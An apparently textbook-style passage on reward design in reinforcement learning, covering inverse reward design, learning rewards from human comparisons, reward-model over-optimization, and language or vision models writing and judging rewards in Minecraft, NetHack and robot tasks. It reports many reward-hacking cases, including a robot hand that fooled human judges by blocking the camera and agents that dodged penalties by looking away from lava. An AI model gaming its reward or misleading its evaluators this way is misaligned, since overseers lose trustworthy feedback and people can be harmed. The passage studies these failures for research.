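The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets. The test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares, and the researchers measured how often the robot's route crossed it.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava, but its weight in the written reward was arbitrary because lava never occurred in training. Another version tested reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive into lava if the reward relied on the wrong sensor. The cautious robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant, so it went to a target that both sensors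 recognized.

In the harder versions, the robot had no feature for lava and received 50 numbers describing each square. The designer's reward came either from a formula fitted to examples of the three familiar terrains or from a classifier that assigned every square to one of those terrains. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that optimized the reward as written. All methods did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes labeled lava as a target before the robot interpreted the reward.

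#### Limits of the method

A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing power, because the agent has to work out the best behavior for many possible rewards. This is feasible on a small grid, but building a house in BASALT can take up to 14,400 steps of keyboard and mouse control. The simple model of the designer also assumes that errors are unrelated, while a real designer may repeat a mistake, such as always forgetting about animals.

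The method also depends on the agent knowing which environments the designer had in mind. The theoretical paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise assumes that the intended reward is too complex to write down exactly. But in its model, the written reward depends on the environment only through the intended reward, so the model doesn't include a designer who adapts the reward to particular training levels.

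Later work makes the designer's part easier. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, so no single rule has to work in all of them. For the village house, a designer could write one rule for a desert village and another for a snowy one. The method then combines these rewards, treating each as independent evidence about the same intended reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the original method and requires only that the agent can assign each possible reward a starting probability and approximately update it.

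Inverse reward design can help when the designer forgot to mention crops, but it helps much less when the wanted result is a matter of taste. It can find the intended reward only if that reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. If the features are counts of blocks and doors, no set of weights will describe a house that suits its village.

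## Learning the reward from human comparisons

A designer who can't list the features of a house that suits its village may still recognize one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues built a reward function from such judgments. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the model's output instead of a written rule. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

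### How the method works

Three processes run at the same time:

- The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the return that the reward model predicts.
- A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behavior and shows them to a person. The person picks one, calls them equally good, or says that they can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
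- The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

The first comparisons use clips of an untrained agent, so that the reward model has learned something before it starts to guide the policy. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations, and the judges compare new clips that show them. The number of comparisons per step falls by about half each time the length of training doubles.

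Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent scores. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. Single frames would have been less informative, since judges need a moment to understand any scene.

### Turning choices into rewards

The reward model gives a number for each step, but the person judges a whole clip. To connect the two, the method adds up the predicted rewards over each clip. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

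P(A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Chess ratings work in a similar way, because the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is a sum over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ_A ln P(A) + μ_B ln P(B)]

If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If they chose B, the values are swapped, and for a tie both are 0.5.

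If the reward totals are 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, then P(A) = e² / (e² + e) = 0.73. The comparison adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick B. Training raises the total of the chosen clip and lowers the other. The gradient on each total has size 0.27 after the expected choice, A, and 0.73 after the surprising one, B. The same network is trained on thousands of choices, so it learns to give high rewards to the kinds of moments that keep appearing in preferred clips.

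People also sometimes choose the wrong clip. If that clip's predicted total reward were 10 points lower than the other's, the formula would add 10 to the loss, and training might distort the network's rewards to fit that one choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which limits the loss from such a mistake to about 3.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted preferences, because both clips are equally long. Comparisons therefore cannot determine this constant, but it can affect behavior in a game that the agent can end early. A positive constant would encourage the agent to stay alive, and a negative one would encourage it to finish quickly. Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from their agents, mainly so that human feedback would be the agents' only information about the task.

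### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward function, which the agent never saw. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more real reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also rewarded behavior that usually comes just before a reward.

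Atari games were harder. For each of seven games, an agent learned from 5,500 human comparisons. The agents improved at most of the games but often scored lower than agents trained on the game's own score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

In Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to pass other cars, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's score. A3C, the standard algorithm in the comparison, learned little from the score because random driving rarely passes a car. Human judges tended to prefer any clip that showed progress toward passing, which gave the agent a useful signal earlier in training. This result comes from a single run, and another algorithm, DQN, did about as well when trained on the game's score.

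The researchers then taught agents behaviors that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons. A person made these comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The game's score would not have encouraged driving this way.

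OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. It multiplied a measure of backward roll by a factor that included the robot's height. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than when trained from comparisons. In this case comparisons saved time and gave a better result, though the researchers made the comparisons themselves and knew exactly what they wanted.

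### Starting from human play

A reward model learns little from comparisons if every clip shows an agent wandering around. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore first had the agent imitate recordings of an expert player. They then trained it using a reward model learned from 500 initial comparisons and 6,300 more over 50 million steps. A person making 750 comparisons an hour would need about nine hours. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's score, which let the researchers test many variants.

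The combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress at all. These are some of the average scores with comparisons made by the program:

| Game | Expert's recordings | Demonstrations and learned reward | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
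| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, meaning better than the expert who made the recordings. In Pong, that expert lost to the game's computer opponent by eight points on average. Still, an agent that only imitated the expert could not have done much better, so the reward model clearly contributed something.

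The low score in Seaquest shows that comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is than another. Choosing a clip worth 100 points over one worth 10 produces the same label as choosing 11 over 10. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers, who are worth a lot of points once they reach the surface. The reward model did not capture how much more valuable a rescue was than a few extra shots, and the agent never learned to surface.

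Human judges did worse than the program in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because they tried to help. In Pong and Breakout, they favored clips in which the agent hit the ball, whether or not it scored, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalized deaths, which didn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Judges also mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs, which had little effect in most games but seriously hurt results in Montezuma's Revenge.

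### Training against a fixed reward model

A reward model that has already led to a good agent can fail when it is reused to train a new one without further human feedback. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the predicted reward climbed steeply while the actual score collapsed.

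The frozen model had learned from the clips that people (or the program) had seen. The new agent found states unlike those in the clips where the model wrongly predicted a high reward, and training made it visit them more often. When judges are still comparing clips during training, such states soon appear in the clips, the judges rate them lower, and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models, although the score dropped temporarily in some other runs.

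Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless volleys. Early clips probably showed many missed balls and few winning shots, so the reward model learned only part of the game.

### When the judge can't see the problem

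New comparisons correct a reward model only if the judges notice what is wrong. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. As Dharna and colleagues explain, the judges saw the scene from only one angle. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked to the judges like a grasp.

The reward model correctly predicted that people would prefer those clips, so more comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the judges see depth. In Minecraft, judges who saw only the front of a house could end up rewarding a facade with nothing behind it, so a designer needs to choose the camera angle and clip length as carefully as the instructions.

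### Over-optimization

Training too hard against a reward model can undo the initial improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models that answered written prompts. Paying people for enough comparisons would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then trained a language model against the smaller models. They could then use the gold model to score the language model's answers at every stage of training.

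The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fit the gold score well:

R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. α describes the early gains, and β how quickly errors in the reward model reduce them. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to its starting value when d reaches 7.4.

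Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they held up better. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. Training on the same data four times made no difference. These numbers apply to language tasks, whereas a few hundred comparisons were enough to teach a robot to do a backflip.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise that varies just as much, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing behavior with a higher predicted reward then raises the true reward by half as much on average, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favoring them after extra length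 has stopped helping.

If every new reward model is as good as the first, collecting fresh comparisons in k equal rounds should add βd ln k to the final gold score. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from zero to 5.1. This estimate is optimistic, since the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimization but helps less with each round.

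#### What later work has added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits some methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same problem with rewards based on written grading criteria. In one medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used in training rose to 72%.

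How far a designer can safely train depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(K, ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Once K exceeds ln M, further training brings no more real improvement, and extra comparisons help only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 2.5 to 3.6. In experiments over that range, the peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely. The labels again came from a large reward model, and the experiments chose among ready-made answers instead of training a policy.

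An imperfect reward model does not always lead to a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model whose every prediction is too high by the same amount. It still ranks all answers correctly, so the error does no harm when picking the highest-scoring answer. Errors matter when they favor behavior that training can easily produce more of.

A robot experiment shows how a rising success rate can hide such errors. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores video. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Agents trained on the simulator's own record of success improved by 13.9 points, with little change in how often they opened the wrong drawer. On a real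 robot, training on the reward model raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 8% to 24%.

The reward model had passed the usual accuracy test. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that got nowhere. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

Training makes an outcome more common if its predicted reward is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed and get a predicted reward of 0.8, 14% open the wrong drawer and get 0.75, and the other 69% get 0.2. A moderate amount of training might multiply each share by exp(2 × reward) and then rescale the shares to add up to 100%. Successes would rise to 34%, and attempts that open the wrong drawer would also rise, to 25%, even though their predicted reward is lower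 than that of successes.

A designer can use this rule before training by sorting the starting agent's episodes by outcome and comparing the average predicted reward for each outcome. Luo and colleagues used it in a second task, stacking a cube, to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong cubes only in the arrangement they predicted, from 20% to 69%.

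*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also gives a theoretical argument for limiting an agent's capability. In its model, a fixed reward based on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to disaster, whether a person wrote the reward or a network learned it. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the disaster and still produces valuable results.

### Confusing means with ends

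Judges often prefer a clip because of what they expect to happen next. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, so a judge will probably prefer a clip of the agent climbing. The method treats that choice as evidence that being on the ladder is good in itself.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) showed that even a slight confusion of means with ends can lead to the worst possible behavior. Its example has only three states. The agent earns 0 in an ordinary state, where it waits for a chance to move to an intermediate state. There it loses 1 point per step, and it can either stay or go on to the goal, where it earns a large reward and returns to the ordinary state.

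Suppose the wait lasts 98 steps on average and the goal earns 100 points. A full round then takes 100 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.99 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is right about everything except the intermediate state, where it gives +5 instead of −1. A full round then earns 105 points under the learned reward, or 1.05 per step, but an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to stay there forever, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the lowest possible in this example.

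Marklund and colleagues also proved that the standard way of fitting a reward model can cause this. Suppose each clip shows a single move, and people choose according to the reward they see plus the reward they expect later. With unlimited data, the fitted reward for each state is then its value (how promising it is for the future) rather than its immediate reward. Longer clips give a mixture of the two.

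The problem is severe when the agent can rarely return to the goal but can easily stay at, or return to, a step on the way, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Marklund and colleagues point to a recording from the frozen-model experiments in which the agent climbs to the top of the ladder and stays there. In Private Eye, the agent walks back and forth under a window where a suspect is hiding. The theorems cover only the three-state example, and the researchers expect real reward models to mix means and ends less neatly, so the recordings illustrate the theory more than they confirm it.

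Hand-written milestone rewards have the same weakness, because a milestone is usually a means to the goal, like the checkpoints in the lap race. A program can be written to reward each milestone only once, but the reward models in the Atari experiments received only the last four frames, so they could not distinguish a first climb from a hundredth. A designer could give the reward model a record of past events, like the one given to the DreamerV3 agent.

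The value of a state would do no harm as a potential for reward shaping, but it causes problems when the agent receives the whole value as a reward at every step.

### Comparing written and learned rewards

| | Hand-written reward | Reward learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Anything a program can compute from the game, including exact amounts and limits | Anything judges can recognize in a clip, including style, but sizes only roughly |
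| Human labor | Hours of programming, then repeated testing and correction | Hundreds of comparisons for a simple movement and thousands for an Atari game, spread over training |
| Transparency | People can read the rule, though they may not foresee its effects | People can inspect predictions, but not a readable rule |
| Typical failure | The agent exploits a loophole or repeats a milestone | The agent finds unfamiliar states with high predicted rewards, or behavior that only looks right |
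| Ease of repair | Quick once somebody finds the fault, but a new rule can have new loopholes | Judges can mark down bad behavior without explaining it, but only if they see it |

The cost of human labor is not always the deciding factor. For their 2017 Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of judging cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that computing cost $25. Judging a village house like those in BASALT would cost far more, because a two-second clip shows very little of the house. A language or vision model can supply the judgments more cheaply, but it makes its own errors.

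### Combining the two

Many written rewards are right about most of the game and badly wrong in a few places. It would be wasteful to throw such a reward away and learn everything from comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction:

new reward = written reward + correction

The method trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its episodes with those of a reference policy, such as an older agent or a simple script. A person says which episode in each pair is better. If the written reward already ranks the pair the same way, the method keeps the correction close to zero. If not, it favors lowering the worse episode's reward over changing the better one's, because most loopholes come from rewarding something too much. It then repeats the process with a new agent.

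In a boat race, for example, the written reward might give 6,000 points for circling and 5,000 for finishing. The person prefers the boat that finishes, so the correction has to subtract more than 1,000 points from circling, but it doesn't need to learn what good steering looks like.

In tests on several of Pan and colleagues' simulations, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons were made by a program that erred at random, so the tests don't show how well the method works when people make systematic mistakes. The method also needs a reference policy that is better than the agent in at least some respects, or the person will have no good behavior to choose.

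Mixing hand-written and learned rewards works best when code can reliably detect part of what the designer wants and people can recognize the rest. For the village house, a program could check that the house is enclosed and count the damaged village blocks, and a reward model could score how well the house fits in. The designer would have to decide how much each part counts, because the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary. It would help to have people compare whole episodes, such as one where the agent builds a beautiful house but damages a neighbor's wall and one where it builds a plain house and damages nothing. When the task is to get a diamond, code that reliably detects one in the inventory is enough, and human comparisons would mostly add errors.

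## Using language and vision models to write or judge the reward

Large pretrained models can now save some of the time that programmers spend writing rewards by hand and that human judges spend making the comparisons from which rewards are learned. A language model can write the reward function as code and revise it based on what the trained agent did. A language or vision model can also replace the human judge and assess the agent's behavior directly.

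### One revision cycle in Minecraft

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write rewards for a Minecraft agent that had already learned basic play by imitation. In their main task, the agent starts deep underground with an iron pickaxe and has 60,000 steps to get within two blocks of diamond ore. Lava is common at that depth and often kills the agent.

GPT-4 has three roles. As designer, it writes the reward as a Python function from a description of the task and a list of available variables, such as the agent's health, its past positions and the distance to the nearest visible block of each type. As critic, it checks the code and can send it back up to three times. As analyst, it reads the last 32 steps of ten failed episodes once an agent has trained on the reward, and suggests changes.

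The designer chooses only whether each reward is positive, negative or zero. The sizes are fixed at 1 for final outcomes, such as success or death, and 0.1 for signs of progress. GPT-4 therefore doesn't have to tune weights, but an agent can earn more from false progress than from success. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so earning 0.1 at every step forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, ten times the reward for reaching the diamond.

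The first reward had this problem, and it took three revisions to get the behavior the researchers wanted:

| Version of the reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Reward for moving, penalty for losing health | Paced back and forth |
| Reward for reaching unvisited positions | Explored, but kept dying in lava |
| Added penalty for having lava in view | Looked up or down so that the lava was off the screen, and stopped exploring properly |
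| Added limit on looking up or down | Turned left or right to avoid the lava and kept searching |

The code for the lava penalty could check only for visible lava, so the agent could avoid the penalty by looking away. GPT-4 found this ordinary detector fault in the recorded steps, and a person could have found it by reading the code. However, the analyst is given only failed episodes. If an agent fooled the success check itself, as with the false crafting table, its episodes would count as successes and the analyst would never receive them.

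The final agent reached a diamond in 45.2% of episodes, compared with 38.9% for the imitation agent it started from. It escaped from lava 70% of the time, up from 47%. An agent rewarded only for success managed 0.5%, often because it got stuck looking up and couldn't dig its way out.

Revising the reward improved results more than the first draft did. Without the critic and the analyst, GPT-4's reward led to a success rate of 35.1%, slightly worse than with no reinforcement learning. Adding the analyst raised it to 43.1%, and adding the critic too raised it to 45.2%. The critic can catch mistakes such as a penalty that would never take effect because its code checks for "magma" when the block is named "lava" in the game.

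The gains were much larger on two short tasks above ground. Success at finding a tree on a plain rose from 2.5% to 73.4%, and success at finding a cow rose from 22.4% to 56.3%. In both tasks, the agent could earn a reward for getting closer to something it could see.

### Searching through hundreds of rewards

In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads the source code of a robot simulator and writes 16 reward functions at once. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the best reward and shows GPT-4 how each of its components changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations of that reward. With five rounds per search and five searches, the system can try 400 rewards per task.

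The resulting rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The search had an advantage because it picked its winners using the same measure as the final comparison, but the researchers also gave the experts' rewards an advantage by using training settings that earlier work had tuned for them.

Eureka picks the best reward using a separate measure of success, which a person has to supply. In 20 of the tasks, this was a simple check of whether the robot had succeeded. GPT-4 therefore writes the reward that helps the agent learn, while a person still defines the task. Booth and colleagues recommend a similar division, with one fixed reward for the task and another that designers tune freely.

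Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) do without that measure in a successor, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They wanted an agent that wins races while following the rules of motorsport, a goal that is hard to express as a number. A language model writes the rewards. A filter then uses the ranking score from Muslimani and colleagues to discard the rewards that conflict most with earlier judgments of recorded driving. After training, a vision model compares every pair of agents using video and driving data, and a person comments only on the winner of these comparisons.

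The system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward function that experts had refined over a long period. The main experiment covered one car on one track, and the human comments came from one of the researchers. People had to give the game's variables clear names and comments before the language model could use them.

Researchers have since proposed many refinements to this kind of search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods on robot tasks with equal amounts of training and found that most performed about equally well. Of the 30 design choices it tested, only four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the feedback and keeping the version of the agent whose reward was highest during training. Extra rounds of revision brought less and less improvement, probably because they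 mostly adjusted the weights of existing reward components.

The same study found that a search can produce bad behavior when its measure of success is faulty. Of 67 agents trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers rated the videos and found all nine unnatural. A simple script that made the robot hop while facing backward scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

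### Comparing video with a sentence

The second approach uses no hand-written rule for the behavior. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a model called MineCLIP on 640,000 short clips from narrated Minecraft videos on YouTube. One part of the model turns a clip into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a sentence. Training makes the two lists similar when the narration belongs to the clip and dissimilar when it doesn't.

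To use MineCLIP as a reward, the designer writes a sentence such as "milk a cow". As the agent plays, the model compares its last 16 frames with that sentence, and the agent earns more reward when they match better. For tasks that the game could check, the researchers also gave a reward for success. These are the success rates:

| Task | MineCLIP and success reward | Hand-written reward | Success reward only |
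|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

The averages are 37%, 45% and 7%. MineCLIP clearly helped, even without access to the game's internal state. Fan and colleagues call it comparable to the hand-written rewards because the difference was not statistically significant. But with eight tasks and three training runs each, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

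MineCLIP can also reward tasks for which the researchers had no success check, such as laying a carpet. For each of four such tasks, people collected 100 successful and 100 failed attempts, and MineCLIP classified nearly all of them correctly. The researchers then used MineCLIP to measure their trained agents' success rates, which came to 97.6% for carpet-laying. This figure is less convincing than the test on human-labeled attempts, because the agent had trained to raise the score of the same model that graded it. Any behavior that MineCLIP misclassified as success would have earned a reward during training and counted as a success afterward.

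A reward based on appearance also helps little when scenes look alike. In Li and colleagues' underground search for diamonds, the agent trained with MineCLIP succeeded 40.5% of the time, barely more than the imitation agent's 38.9%. They attribute the small gain to the similarity of underground scenes.

### A language model's preferences in NetHack

NetHack describes many events in short text messages, which appear on 10% to 20% of screens. *Motif*, the method behind the agent that hallucinated the Oracle, has a language model judge these messages. Klissarov and colleagues gave Llama 2 pairs of messages from recorded games and asked which was the better sign for the player, allowing it to choose neither. They then trained a small reward model on its answers, using the same kind of formula that turns human comparisons into rewards. The agent trains on the small model's rewards, so the language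 model doesn't have to run during play.

If r is the reward model's output for a message and N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, the agent receives

r / N^β if r is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε removes weak preferences, which are more likely to be mistakes. Dividing by N^β keeps the agent from repeating one event for reward. With β = 1, for example, a message worth 0.9 earns 0.9 the first time, 0.45 the second and 0.3 the third.

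An agent trained only on this reward got a higher NetHack score than one trained on the score itself. In tasks that required reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, agents without the language model's reward never succeeded, while agents with it made substantial progress. One likely reason is that Llama 2 favors messages such as "The door opens." The agent gets a reward for opening a door before finding anything behind it, which makes exploration easier to learn.

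Preferring a door for what may lie behind it also treats means as ends, the error Marklund and colleagues describe. Dividing by N^β limits the effect of this error.

Klissarov and colleagues first checked that Llama 2 had enough knowledge of NetHack, then evaluated the reward mainly by how the agent played. They could change how it played by adding a sentence to Llama 2's instructions. An agent trained with a preference for gold collected 106% more of it, and one trained with a preference for combat killed 150% more monsters. A preference for going deeper increased descents by only 17%. None of the three messages listed as most preferred for that agent mentions stairs, so the messages may have given Llama 2 little information about descending.

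### Gemini as task setter and judge

The agent in *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, plays 3D games from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse. It is a version of Gemini that learned from human play and then from tasks with automatic success checks. To learn a game it was not trained on, it practices with two other Gemini models. One sets a task that the agent can probably achieve in its current situation. The other scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.

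The agent trains on its own scored attempts, then plays again. Before using the judge, the researchers adjusted its instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

They tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game. At first, the agent passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players. As with MineCLIP's carpet result, the model that supplied the reward also measured the improvement.

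A second test in ASKA is better evidence, because it measured what the agent achieved in the game. A person instructed the agent to work through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. After practicing on tasks that Gemini had set, the agent got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

The researchers also let the agent practice in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds. Gemini again supplied the agent's scores, which often rose by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where the agent had not practiced.

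For their main comparisons with people, the researchers instead read the game's state where they could, looked for on-screen text in commercial games, and otherwise asked five people to rate each video. They also tightened the text checks so that a message has to stay on the screen for several seconds and, in some tasks, the agent may take only a few more actions after finishing. This makes it harder for an agent to succeed by opening the right menu in passing.

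### Code and judgment fail differently

A reward written as code has the same weaknesses whether a person or GPT-4 wrote it, but people can read the code. If someone notices the agent constantly looking at the ceiling, for example, they can find the line responsible and test a replacement on old recordings.

A model can judge tasks that nobody can write a rule for, but its judgment depends on what it can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people rated from video how well robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's scores for simple arm movements such as pressing a button. The correlation fell to 0.36 for patient-care tasks and 0.26 for humanoid robots, where success depends on force or speed. Faults in the benchmarks may partly explain the low figures, but a vision model is unlikely to see a force that people can't.

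RDA has a vision model look for failures in recordings of the agent, whereas Eureka gives GPT-4 only numbers from training. Among the published methods compared, only RDA relied entirely on visual judgments, and its results were less consistent on the care and humanoid tasks. Its vision model also scored videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome, until people noticed and recorded the videos again.

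A wrong judgment is also harder to fix than wrong code. The designer can reword the instructions, but in NetHack a small change in wording led to completely different behavior. More capable judges should make fewer mistakes, although Dharna and colleagues warn that large pretrained models have not solved reward hacking and can make it worse.

It helps to give the judge numbers as well as pictures, as the Gran Turismo system does with its driving data. The designer still needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the judge, so that the judge's mistakes don't also distort the evaluation.

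### How benchmarks score general-purpose models in 2026

General-purpose models can also play a game from written instructions, without training on its reward. A designer still has to measure how well they play, but the measure only has to separate good play from bad, not help an untrained agent learn. Most benchmarks from 2026 still use something a program can detect, whether a milestone, a win, a finishing time or the game's own score.

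Milestones are most useful when few models finish the game. Yi and colleagues defined 22 for Minecraft, and *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 on the way to the first gym badge in Pokémon. When models played Pokémon from the screen, Kimi K3 got stuck early, while Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 earned the badge.

The milestones couldn't rank those three models, so the benchmark also counts the frames each one needed:

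| Player | Frames to the first badge |
|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 |

Finishing time can continue to distinguish between models as long as a faster route exists. Speedrunners often look for glitches, so an exploit that would ruin an ordinary reward may be what this measure is meant to find.

Other benchmarks count successes. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports the share of short tasks that each model completes in several Game Boy games, and the best average was 49.3%. Models handled menus fairly well but often failed to walk up to a character or an object and interact with it. A single score for the whole game would not have shown this weakness.

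*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) has models write programs that play games, and bases its strategy ratings on the games' own scores. A familiar weakness of such scores is that they may not distinguish between the weakest programs. For example, programs by Claude Sonnet 5 and MiniMax-M3 both scored 0 in Flappy Bird, though one may have come closer to passing the first obstacle.

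When no program can detect the result, people can judge it instead. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still lists BASALT as a benchmark for such tasks.

Even when wins can be counted reliably, the designer must decide what else to score. *DiG-bench* (2026) tests whether players can work out the rules of 70 unfamiliar games. Gemini beat 18 games without the rules and 69 with them, which suggests that the benchmark measures the ability to discover rules. It doesn't penalize extra steps, because it is meant to encourage players to experiment. ARC-AGI-3, another set of unfamiliar games, scores efficiency, so a player that experiments for a long time before winning can do well on DiG-bench but lose points on ARC-AGI-3.
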